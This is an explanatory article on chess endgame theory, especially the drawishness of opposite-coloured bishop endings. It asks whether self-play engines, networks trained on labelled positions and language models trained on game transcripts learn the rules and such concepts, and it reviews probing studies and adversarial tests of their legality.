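# Can machine learning discover chess concepts, such as the drawishness of opposite-coloured bishop endings, without being given the rules?

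## The ending, the engines and the terms

A position has opposite-coloured bishops when each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. If only kings and pawns remain beside them, the game ends in a draw unusually often. One extra pawn rarely wins, and even two, which decide most other endings, may not be enough. Drawishness is the players' term for a type of position's raised chance of ending in a draw, given the material (the pieces and pawns) on the board.

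Drawishness is a remote consequence of the rules of chess. People worked it out through play and analysis, then passed it on in books. A programmer can write the concept into a computer program, or a learning program may learn it from examples, as it might learn the value of a rook. Some learning programs have also had to work out how the pieces move. Three questions about any learning program therefore need separate answers: whether anyone gave it the rules, whether anyone gave it the concept, and whether researchers can find the concept inside it and show that it affects the program's play.

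### Why a bishop keeps its colour

If the files (the columns, a to h) are numbered from 1 to 8, like the ranks (the rows), a square is dark when its file and rank numbers add up to an even number and light when they add up to an odd one. For example, c1 is dark because 3 + 1 = 4. A diagonal move of *k* squares changes the file by *k* and the rank by *k*, up or down, so the sum changes by 2*k*, −2*k* or 0, all of which are even. A bishop that starts on a dark square therefore stays on dark squares for the whole game and can never attack, defend or block anything on a light one.

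*Dvoretsky's Endgame Manual* (Dvoretsky, 2020) gives a position with same-coloured bishops in which White has a bishop and a pawn on d6 against a lone black bishop, which holds up the pawn by guarding d7. White first puts the bishop on d7 and drives the black bishop off its diagonal. When the black bishop switches to a second diagonal that covers d7, White blocks it on c6 and the pawn promotes. If the bishops were on opposite colours, White's bishop could not drive the black bishop away or block its diagonal, because the attacking bishop cannot reach any square that the defending bishop guards, and only the king and pawns can fight for those squares.

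### A blockade two pawns down

In one opposite-coloured bishop ending, White has pawns on d5 and e5, a light-squared bishop, and a king close enough to protect the e5-pawn. Black has only a king on e7 and a bishop on c7, both dark squares. White cannot win despite being two pawns ahead.

Black moves the bishop from c7 to b8 and back. From either square it guards d6 and attacks the pawn on e5. If White pushes the d-pawn to d6, Black's bishop takes it, White's e-pawn recaptures, and Black's king takes that pawn too. White then has only a king and bishop, which cannot give checkmate. If White pushes the other pawn to e6, both pawns stand on light squares and Black permanently controls the dark squares in front of them. If the white king goes to c5 to support the push to d6, it no longer defends the e5-pawn, and the black bishop takes it. White's bishop cannot help in any of these lines because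 the squares that matter are all dark.

This is a small example of a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break despite extra material. A fortress needs blocked pawns, a barrier against the enemy king and a supply of harmless waiting moves. Players may not pass, so a defender who runs out of waiting moves falls into zugzwang, where every legal move does damage. With the white pawns one rank further on, on d6 and e6, White normally wins, because the defending bishop no longer has a waiting move that keeps its hold on the pawns.

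In an opposite-coloured bishop ending against Joël Lautier in 2003, Sergei Rublevsky deliberately gave up a pawn, went three pawns down and still drew. Müller (2023), in *Building a fortress*, concludes that the placing of the pieces often matters more than material in these endings. Dvoretsky calls it a vital principle of strategy to keep one's pawns off the colour of one's own bishop, since they get in its way and leave holes on the other colour. But the defender in these endings often puts pawns on the bishop's colour, where the bishop can protect them and the enemy bishop cannot attack them.

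### When the draw fails

Blockades break down most often when the attacker has two passed pawns far apart. (A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own or adjacent files.) The defending king stops one pawn and the bishop stops the other. The attacking king then walks to the pawn held by the bishop, and the defender has to give up the bishop for it. As a rule of thumb, the attacker needs more than one file between the pawns to win, and otherwise the game is drawn.

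The rule has exceptions, and strong players have lost drawn games because they didn't know them. In 1971 a player named Miller resigned against Anthony Saidy with three files between the enemy pawns, trusting a statement in Reuben Fine's *Basic Chess Endings* that pawns so far apart win. The position was a draw because Miller's king was placed so that the black king could not get through on either side.

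Rook pawns, the pawns on the edge of the board, are an important exception. A white pawn on the a-file promotes on a8, a light square. If White's bishop moves on dark squares and the black king reaches that corner in time, the bishop can never drive it out. The game is then a draw, although a bishop and pawn would beat a bare king almost anywhere else. Players call this the wrong-coloured bishop or the wrong rook pawn, and an endgame study by Gioachino Greco used it as early as 1623. It gives the weaker side a second way to draw opposite-coloured bishop endings. The defending bishop sacrifices itself for the attacker's other pawn, however far away it is, and the king stays in the corner. Alexander Alekhine and Edward Lasker agreed a draw on these grounds in New York in 1924, although three files separated Lasker's pawns.

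Other pieces affect the result more than pawns do. The grandmaster Edmar Mednis advised a player who is behind in material to look for drawing chances in an ending with only bishops and pawns. His second principle was that with queens or rooks still on the board, opposite-coloured bishops favour whichever side has the attack. The difference in colour that helps the defender in a pure bishop ending helps the attacker here, because the attacking bishop hits squares that the defending bishop cannot cover, and a queen or rook can join in on squares of either colour. The attacker can also give up a rook for the defending bishop to break open a fortress. Müller (2017), in *Two bishops and two outside pawns*, calls the combination of these two principles a paradox. According to Gserper, in *How To Win 'Dead Drawn' Endgames*, students regularly miss the second and announce a dead draw as soon as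 they see the bishops.

Good players make use of the drawishness of opposite-coloured bishop endings well before they reach one. Jan Hein Donner was losing to Bobby Fischer in a 1966 game, but he traded pieces until only opposite-coloured bishops and pawns remained, and drew.

### How often these endings are drawn

Exact figures for this well-known ending are hard to find. For *How Drawish Are Opposite-Coloured Bishops?* (2023), an amateur who had never seen the tendency quantified searched a personal database and found 72 games that reached the pure ending, of which 42 (58.3%) were draws. A reader replied with a count of 54 draws in 77 games, or about 70%. Both samples are tiny, come from club players, and mix level positions with ones where one side was ahead.

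In a 2004 handbook, the grandmaster John Emms wrote that opposite-coloured bishop endings with one pawn against none are trivial draws 99% of the time. He put the draws at about half with two pawns against none, whereas over 90% would be wins if the bishops were on the same colour. With three pawns against none, 90% are wins. Müller and Konoval (2018) also write, in *Understanding Minor Piece Endgames*, that two extra pawns usually win with same-coloured bishops.

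Exhaustive computer counts also exist, though they do not measure quite the right thing. *3-5-Man chess data* (Haworth, 2001) gives the share of draws among all legal positions with up to five pieces, assuming perfect play. The figures below compare the endings in which each side has one piece of the same kind and one side has an extra pawn.

| Ending | Drawn, side with the pawn to move | Drawn, other side to move |
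|---|---|---|
| Bishop and pawn against bishop | 58.70% | 86.90% |
| Knight and pawn against knight | 50.81% | 77.22% |
| Rook and pawn against rook | 33.02% | 54.39% |
| Queen and pawn against queen | 31.21% | 51.20% |

Bishops are the most drawish of the four, but Haworth's count combines same-coloured and opposite-coloured bishops in one row. If Emms's 99% is about right, the opposite-coloured positions must have a draw rate well above the row's average, and the same-coloured ones must fall below it. The count also weights every legal position equally, including many where the player to move can take an undefended piece, and most of them would not occur in a real game. Emms's figures are therefore the more useful guide to the ending itself, with Haworth's as a check on the general direction.

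### Three parts of the idea

Saying that a player "knows about" opposite-coloured bishops implies several things, only some of which might be true of a given program.

Recognition is the simplest. It means telling positions with opposite-coloured bishops from those without them, which requires only counting the bishops and comparing the colours of the two squares they stand on.

Expectation means that the bishops lead a program to rate such a position as more likely to end in a draw. Suppose White is a pawn up with opposite-coloured bishops. Shifting the black bishop one square sideways keeps the material identical but puts both bishops on the same colour. A program with the expectation should generally rate White's chances higher after the shift. A single pair of positions proves little, since the shifted bishop also attacks different squares, but a consistent difference over many pairs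 would be hard to explain any other way.

Most of what a strong player knows about the ending concerns the exceptions: widely separated passed pawns, a wrong rook pawn, and rooks or queens still on the board. A program that halved every advantage whenever it detected opposite-coloured bishops would have recognition and expectation, but it would still misjudge the position that Miller resigned and a middlegame where the bishops help an attack.

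### How a chess program judges a position

An engine is a program that plays chess. Its evaluation of a position is its estimate of the result, given as a number or a set of probabilities. Traditional engines count in pawns, so +1.0 means that White's advantage is worth roughly one extra pawn, and a negative number favours Black. Search is looking ahead through possible moves and evaluating the positions reached. Search and evaluation make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, an engine with a crude evaluation can play well if it searches deep enough to find a coming capture or checkmate. Fortresses are difficult for engines that work this way, because searching deeper only finds more positions in which one side is still two pawns up.

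A tablebase is a database that gives the exact result of every position with few pieces, so no estimate is needed. Its makers start from checkmates and known wins and work backwards, marking each earlier position from which a player can force one of them. Positions that neither side can win are draws. Complete tables cover seven pieces, including kings and pawns, which comes to about 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> positions. Eight-piece tables would have to cover nearly a hundred times as many. The free chess site Lichess has put part of the eight-piece tables online. According to Lichess' *Op1*, this part covers positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in practice. The blockade described above has six pieces, so a tablebase gives its exact result.

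An engine's evaluation of a position can differ widely from the exact result. A player writing on Lichess about the wrong rook pawn gave the engine Stockfish a position where White can force a draw in three moves. Stockfish found the moves but scored the final position at −1.7, a clear advantage for Black, instead of zero. People don't always achieve the exact result either. Thiel, in *Chess endgame statistics*, recalls that in 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne had a theoretical win with a queen against a rook but failed to beat the computer BELLE within the moves allowed. So "drawish" can mean that perfect play leads to a draw, or that games between actual players tend to end in one. A program that learns from game results is learning the second meaning.

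### Networks that learn to play

Many of the relevant programs use a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings change during training until its outputs fit the data. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, established the design that later programs followed. Its network takes in a position and has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head gives the expected result as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The search uses the policy head to choose which moves to examine and the value head to evaluate the positions it reaches.

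AlphaZero trained by self-play, meaning on games it played against itself. The network started with random settings, so its first games were close to nonsense. After each batch of games, training adjusted the policy head towards the moves that the search favoured and the value head towards the results of the games. The improved network then played the next batch. Training used no human games or advice about bishops, so anything the network learned about opposite-coloured bishops must have come from how its own games ended.

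A single expected result hides something that matters for drawishness. Counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the value is

*v* = P(win) − P(loss).

A position with a 5% chance of a win, 90% of a draw and 5% of a loss has *v* = 0. So does one with chances of 45%, 10% and 45%, although it is much less likely to be drawn. Some later networks therefore have a win-draw-loss head, a value output that gives separate probabilities for the three outcomes. In a network without one, drawishness can show only indirectly, as a value closer to zero than the extra pawns would suggest.

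Elo, the usual rating scale for players and programs, has the same blind spot. A difference in points predicts the expected score between two players, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings give 0.5 and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The formula leaves open how many of the games are draws. An analyst writing on Lichess found that the draw rate between equally rated players is higher among stronger players, which the formula cannot express. A rise in a program's Elo therefore tells nobody whether the program has learned anything about a particular ending.

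### What "concept" means here

For research on chess networks, a concept is a function that people can state and that maps a position to a number or a yes/no answer. Examples are the number of passed pawns and whether a side has the bishop pair. A position has opposite-coloured bishops if each side has exactly one bishop and *f*<sub>w</sub> + *r*<sub>w</sub> + *f*<sub>b</sub> + *r*<sub>b</sub> is odd, where *f*<sub>w</sub> and *r*<sub>w</sub> are the white bishop's file and rank, and *f*<sub>b</sub> and *r*<sub>b</sub> are the black bishop's.

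This definition doesn't require understanding, language or the ability to explain why the blockade holds. The formula above is enough to recognise the ending every time, but a person could apply it without suspecting that such positions tend to be draws. Drawishness fits the definition less well because the chance of a draw depends on who is playing. A researcher first has to choose a proxy, such as the tablebase result or the share of draws in a collection of games.

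The definition also makes it fairly easy to find a concept somewhere in a network. A network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way from the position to its outputs. Because the input contains the position, a researcher can in principle recover any function of the position from the first layer, even before the network has learned anything. Researchers can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one by how simply they can read the concept from the activations, and by whether altering it there changes the network's moves and evaluations.

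## What each kind of system is told about the rules

The rules of chess specify how each piece moves, what the board looks like after a move, when the game is over and who has won, and a program can have some of this information without the rest. Two rules about the end of the game matter most for drawishness. The game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if each side makes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. When a defender holds a blockade by moving a bishop back and forth, one of these rules eventually ends the game, unless the players agree a draw first. A program that lacks these rules can learn only from the results of games that this shuffling leads to a draw.

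Systems therefore differ in how much of the rules they are given. The table compares AlphaZero with four other designs. MuZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. DeepChess and the ChessBench networks learned from labelled positions. Transcript models are language models trained only on the written moves of games, and according to *Mixture of Masters* (2026) they have to infer which moves are legal from statistical patterns alone.

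| System | What it receives | What it must work out | Where chess knowledge gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | A simulator of the rules, all legal moves, counters for repetition and the fifty-move rule, results of its own games | Which moves and positions are good | The format of boards and moves |
| MuZero | Legal moves in the actual position, recent boards, results of its own games | Also what follows a move, and when an imagined game is over | The same format, and a simulator that runs the real games |
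| DeepChess | Positions from won and lost games | Which of two positions is better | A search that knows the rules, and the skill of the engines that played the games |
| ChessBench networks | Single positions, with Stockfish's estimate for every legal move | How to match Stockfish without searching | Stockfish's judgement, and a list of legal moves |
| Transcript models | The written moves of games | Where the pieces stand, how they move and which moves are good | The skill of the players who chose the moves |

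### AlphaZero's inputs and training loop

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero "perfect knowledge of the game rules", but no human games, piece values, opening book or tablebase. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to search AlphaZero for human concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* because it had trained without human games.

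Some of that knowledge is in the input, a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. Each of the last eight positions takes up 14 planes, 12 for the pieces (six types for each player) and two for repetitions. The remaining seven give the player's colour, the move count, the four castling rights and the number of moves without progress. In each position, all of a player's bishops share one plane, whatever the colour of their squares. Nothing in the input marks light and dark squares, so the network has to learn any difference between the two kinds of bishop.

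The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways to move a piece). Having "three squares diagonally" as a ready-made option probably gives the network little help with bishops, because Silver and colleagues got almost the same final result with a plain list of moves. The program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, so the network never has to learn that a bishop can't move like a rook.

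Nearly every step of self-play also uses the rules. To choose a move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a sequence of moves, favouring those with a high probability from the policy head, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. The simulator supplies the position after each move and the legal replies. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, unless the position is checkmate or a draw under the rules, in which case the search uses the exact result. The search then averages this value into every position on the path. After the simulations, AlphaZero picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it.

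When the game ends, the simulator supplies the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + *c*‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>.

Here *v* is the value head's output, *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the policy head's probability for move *a*, and π<sub>*a*</sub> is the share of simulations that tried that move. The first term adjusts the value head, the second adjusts the policy head, and the third discourages large settings.

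A network could learn drawishness from the first term without anyone naming the concept. Minimising squared error moves *v* towards the average result. If the side with an extra pawn wins one game in ten from a certain type of position and draws the rest, the best value for that type is +0.1. The network can reduce its error by distinguishing such positions from others with the same material.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

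### MuZero's own model of the game

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the position after a move, to list the legal moves there and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a learned model. MuZero consists of three functions:

- The representation function *h* turns the recent boards into a list of numbers called a hidden state: *s*<sub>0</sub> = *h*(boards).
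- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state: *s*<sub>*k*</sub> = *g*(*s*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*k*</sub>).
- The prediction function *f* gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state: (*p*<sub>*k*</sub>, *v*<sub>*k*</sub>) = *f*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>).

The search looks ahead by applying *g* repeatedly, without setting up a board. For training, the program takes a position from a finished game, applies *h* once, and then applies *g* five times with the moves that actually followed. At each step it compares the output of *f* with the search probabilities and the result from the real game. Training never compares the hidden state with the real board, so the hidden state may leave out a pawn as long as the predictions are accurate.

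MuZero still gets a good deal of help from a simulator, which runs the real games, updates the board after each move, lists the legal moves and reports the result. During its search, MuZero has to predict how play will continue without the simulator. It has no list of legal moves there, but the network soon stops proposing moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

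MuZero's designers chose its chess input with the fifty-move rule in mind. AlphaZero's input goes back eight positions, but Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero the last 100 in chess, "to allow correct prediction of draws". That is just long enough for the fifty-move rule, because fifty moves by each side make 100 positions.

In chess, MuZero reached AlphaZero's playing strength with both running 800 simulations per move. A program can therefore play at a superhuman level without a rules simulator in its search. In Go, MuZero's learned model performed about as well as AlphaZero's perfect one even when both searched for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

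### How accurate the learned model is

Strong play doesn't prove that MuZero's model follows the rules closely, and the studies that examined the model used games other than chess. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari video games. They added a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board. In the two board games, the pictures stayed accurate for several moves ahead but were blurred after twenty. The Atari models did worse. The decoder was part of the training, which rewarded hidden states that preserve the board. The original MuZero has no such reward, so its hidden states may preserve the board less well than these results suggest.

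The search also explored impossible positions. In Gomoku, these included placing stones on occupied points and playing on after one side had won. This did little harm, because the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In Go, the model's overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out when the search averaged them. More search kept improving play in both board games, but very large searches made play worse in two of the Atari games.

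In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found a different limit in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model's error was larger for short sequences of actions that MuZero was less likely to choose. When the search treated all actions as equally promising instead of following the policy head, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments. The policy head apparently keeps the search on lines where the model is reliable. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) also reports that imagined sequences of hidden states drift away from those the network computes from real observations.

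MuZero learns a model of the game that is less exact than the rules and works best for the moves it tends to play. That may be enough for it to learn that opposite-coloured bishop endings are often drawn. If the model allowed a bishop to move to squares of the other colour, it would mispredict the results of blockades, and training would tend to correct the error. None of these studies tested this in chess.

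### Learning from labelled positions

DeepChess had less to learn from than MuZero in one respect, because it never played a game during training. In *DeepChess*, David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016) trained the network "without incorporating the rules of the game" on 640,000 games from CCRL, a rating list for chess engines. The network received one position from a game that White won and one from a game that Black won, and had to pick the one that was better for White. It was right for 98% of the test pairs. The test positions were set aside individually rather than by whole game, so many of them probably came from games that the network had partly seen.

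DeepChess still needed the rules to play. David and colleagues replaced the evaluation in Falcon, a grandmaster-level engine, with their network, while Falcon's search generated the legal moves. The combination scored 51.5–48.5 against the original Falcon, whose evaluation had taken nearly ten years of manual tuning. This is good evidence that a network can learn to evaluate positions from game results.

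The choice of data matters more for drawishness. David and colleagues left all the drawn games, about 40% of the collection, out of DeepChess's training data because including them didn't help. DeepChess did well on their tests of piece values, but it has no output for a draw. At best it could learn that the winner of an opposite-coloured bishop ending is hard to predict.

The ChessBench networks learned from an engine's opinions instead of results. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. A formula turned Stockfish's score *c*, in hundredths of a pawn, into a winning percentage:

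win% = 100 / (1 + e<sup>−0.00368208*c*</sup>).

The largest network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million adjustable settings, learned to predict this percentage from a text description of the position and a move. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest prediction, without looking ahead to later moves.

This network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. This may be because people resign lost positions while programs play on, and the network was sometimes slow to finish off a won game. In a tournament between programs it was also rated 2299, compared with 1992 for AlphaZero's value head without search, 2470 for AlphaZero with search, and 2711 for Stockfish at the setting that produced the labels.

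Human knowledge can reach the network indirectly, through the labels Stockfish provides. Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with its own network, which learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. The labels can also pass on mistakes. Stockfish scored the drawn position with the wrong rook pawn, described earlier, at −1.7, which the formula converts to a winning chance of about 35% for the weaker side, although a certain draw should count as 50%. A network that learned from such labels would reproduce the error, and this would count as correct in training.

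### Goldberg's objection

The ChessBench network was given a number for every legal move, and Stockfish may have examined some 250,000 positions to produce each one. Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, calls this learning from a superhuman expert. Someone who watches a game sees the moves and the result, and has to work out which moves were responsible. Goldberg therefore argues that the ChessBench result does not show that a network can learn chess just by watching games, though many readers took it that way, and adds that the researchers never claimed that it did.

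The second part of the objection is that the network is shown a single position, so it doesn't have to discover that earlier moves are mostly irrelevant. A single position also doesn't let it detect a threefold repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a hand-written rule that sets a move's winning chance to 50% if it would repeat the position for the third time. Goldberg doubts that watching complete games would help much, because strong players avoid repetitions when they are winning, so the rule rarely shows up in play.

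Commenting on Goldberg's essay, yuxi-liu-wired blamed the incomplete input rather than learning from observation, and argued that an ideal learner could find the simplest set of rules that fits the games and then improve through self-play. The point about the input is fair, because AlphaZero and MuZero both receive earlier positions. But the ideal learner is a mathematical abstraction that nobody can build, so we can infer little from it about what an actual network would learn.

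In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size on ChessBench positions, with Stockfish's best move as the only label. The network could choose any move, legal or not. In 2,000 positions like those it was trained on, it always chose a legal move. The researchers had removed from training every position in which one player has two bishops on squares of the same colour, which can happen only after a pawn promotes to a bishop. The network chose a legal move in 97.6% of such positions. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the figure was 90.2%.

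A network can evidently learn from labelled positions how the pieces move, without being given a list of legal moves. This fits Goldberg's expectation that legal moves would be easy to learn, but it means the claim that the ChessBench set-up can't teach the rules is too broad. The claim does hold for the repetition rule, because a single position doesn't show whether it has occurred before.

The objection about labels is stronger, and it applies even more to concepts than to rules. If a ChessBench network rates opposite-coloured bishop endings as drawish, it may have learned this from Stockfish's evaluations. AlphaZero and MuZero could not have learned it that way, because they were trained without an engine's evaluations.

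## Learning the moves and the board from game records

The ChessBench networks had to learn how the pieces move, but their input included the position. A transcript model is given only the written moves, so it also has to infer where the pieces are.

### Why a board helps to predict moves

Researchers train transcript models like other language models. A program splits each game record into units called tokens, and the network gives a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network to reduce

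*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *P*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token that actually came next. *L* is low when the network gives high probabilities to the moves that the players chose. The records contain no illegal moves, so any probability that the network gives to one raises *L*.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 is f1b5. Each square is one token, and the network starts by treating the 64 squares as unrelated symbols. The notation doesn't show that f1 and e2 are adjacent, that a bishop stands on f1, or that bishops move diagonally.

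This notation makes the network easy to test. Suppose a game begins e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4, h7h6, and a researcher then adds the token f1. The network has to predict where the piece on f1 will go, and the legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If it predicts g1, it has probably failed to represent the piece as a bishop. If it predicts g2, it has probably failed to represent the white pawn there.

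Memorising whole games would be of little help to a network, because new games soon depart from old ones. Different move orders can also lead to the same position. For example, d2d4, d7d5, c2c4, e7e6 and c2c4, e7e6, d2d4, d7d5 put the same pieces on the same squares, so the legal replies are the same. A network that keeps track of the board can treat the two alike instead of learning the replies twice. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that if a distinction between inputs helps to predict the next token, training pushes the network to draw it. But this only shows that tracking the board would be useful. A network might instead rely on partial rules that work in most positions.

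### Legal moves from 200,000 games

Toshniwal and colleagues trained the same network on three collections of games and tested each version on 1,000 positions from games it had not seen. The positions came 51 to 100 moves into a game, counting each side's moves separately. For each position, the network received the starting square of the move actually played and had to predict the destination. The last three columns show the number of illegal answers of each main kind.

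| Training games | Legal answers | Piece cannot move that way | Another piece is in the way | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

When trained on more games, the network almost stopped making moves that the piece could never make, such as moving a bishop along a file. The other two kinds of error fell more slowly. To avoid them, the network has to work out the positions of several pieces from the game record and combine them.

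The network did this better with the whole record. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited it to the last 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, the share of legal answers fell from 97.7% to 95.8%. A piece that has not moved for a long time may not appear in those recent moves. They also added the letter of the moving piece to some of the training moves, so that they could enter B, for bishop, and have the network predict which square the bishop would move from. When they entered the type of piece that actually moved next, a network trained on 200,000 games always predicted a square with a movable piece of that type. When they entered another type, it did so 99.6% of the time.

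The network also learned something about which moves players prefer. It predicted the exact destination 52% of the time, compared with about 20% for a random choice among the legal destinations.

### Othello-GPT

Toshniwal and colleagues judged the network only by its answers. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked inside a network trained on transcripts of Othello, a simpler board game in which each new disc turns over the enemy discs it traps. A transcript gives only the square of each new disc, so the network has to infer which discs have changed colour.

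Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. Tested on games with all four openings, this copy still made only 0.02% illegal predictions.

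Li and colleagues then used probes, small models trained to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while probes on an untrained network were wrong on about a quarter. They also changed the activations so that the probe predicted a different colour for one disc. The network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

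These probes were nonlinear, and linear ones did badly, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work if they classify discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the original network, in which it first updates its record of the board and then computes the legal moves from that record.

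### Karvonen's chess networks

The early Othello results came from networks trained on random games. Attempts to find and edit a representation of the board had gone poorly in a network trained on about 130,000 human games. Karvonen (2024) suspected that this was too few games, and in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* trained chess networks on 16 million human games from Lichess. The larger network had 50 million parameters and read games in ordinary chess notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3), one character at a time. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

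Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy on the trained network and 74.7% on an untrained one. The untrained figure is high partly because most squares are usually empty. The probes were most accurate about three quarters of the way through the trained network, which suggests that most of its layers compute the position and the rest select a move.

Karvonen tested whether the network uses this board by deleting pieces that the network was about to move. To delete a pawn on c2, for example, Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations and left the game record unchanged. If the network uses the board, it should then choose moves that would be legal without the pawn. The edit raised the share of such moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low without the edit mostly because the network went on to move the piece in question.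 The method was somewhat crude, since deleting one pawn also blurred the network's representation of the other pawns.

The network had also learned about the players' strength. From its activations, a probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Nobody had given the network any ratings, but weak and strong players choose different moves, so estimating a player's strength helps to predict the next move.

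Karvonen then changed this estimate. He averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations. The network's score against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300, rose from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference instead lowered the score to 11.9%. The gain was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A probe classed 99.4% of such openings as weak players' games, so the unaltered network was probably imitating weak play when it could have played better.

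A model trained on game transcripts predicts the moves the players are likely to make, which may differ from the moves needed to win or draw. This complicates any search for drawishness in the model. If a record looks like a game between beginners, the model might predict losing moves in an ending that grandmasters always hold.

*Mixture of Masters* reports that copies of Karvonen's network, each trained further on one grandmaster's games, all played better than the original.

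### How a faulty rule can go unnoticed

A network can make mostly legal moves and still have learned a rule badly, if the rule seldom matters. The network that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on 200,000 games made legal moves 97.7% of the time. In most of their test positions, the king was not in check and another piece was about to move. Excluding those where the network made another kind of error, there were 835 such cases, and the network never exposed its own king. In 26 cases the king was in check and another piece had to block the attack or capture the attacker. The network failed in seven of these, or 27%.

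Training on good players' games also hides gaps in a network's knowledge. These games contain no illegal moves and few terrible ones, so a network can learn to avoid both without distinguishing between them. For example, it might never move a king next to a certain enemy piece because good players don't, without having learned which of those moves are illegal.

Even rare errors add up over a game. If a network makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 92% chance (0.998<sup>40</sup>) of making 40 legal moves in a row. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that for systems with a finite number of states, a model recovers the true rules if and only if its next-token predictions are exact. Measuring how often a model's top prediction is legal is a much weaker test.

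### Opponents that look for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample is enough to show that a model is not sound, so they built opponents to find one. The strongest opponent plays White and picks the legal move, however absurd as chess, after which the model gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

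Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on six collections of games, three of them random and three by people or engines. None was sound. Two of the models, trained only to predict the next token, show how little the usual measure reveals:

| | Model trained on 10 million random games | Model trained on 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in ordinary test games | 99.86% | 99.85% |
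| Attacks that forced an error | 97% | 39% |

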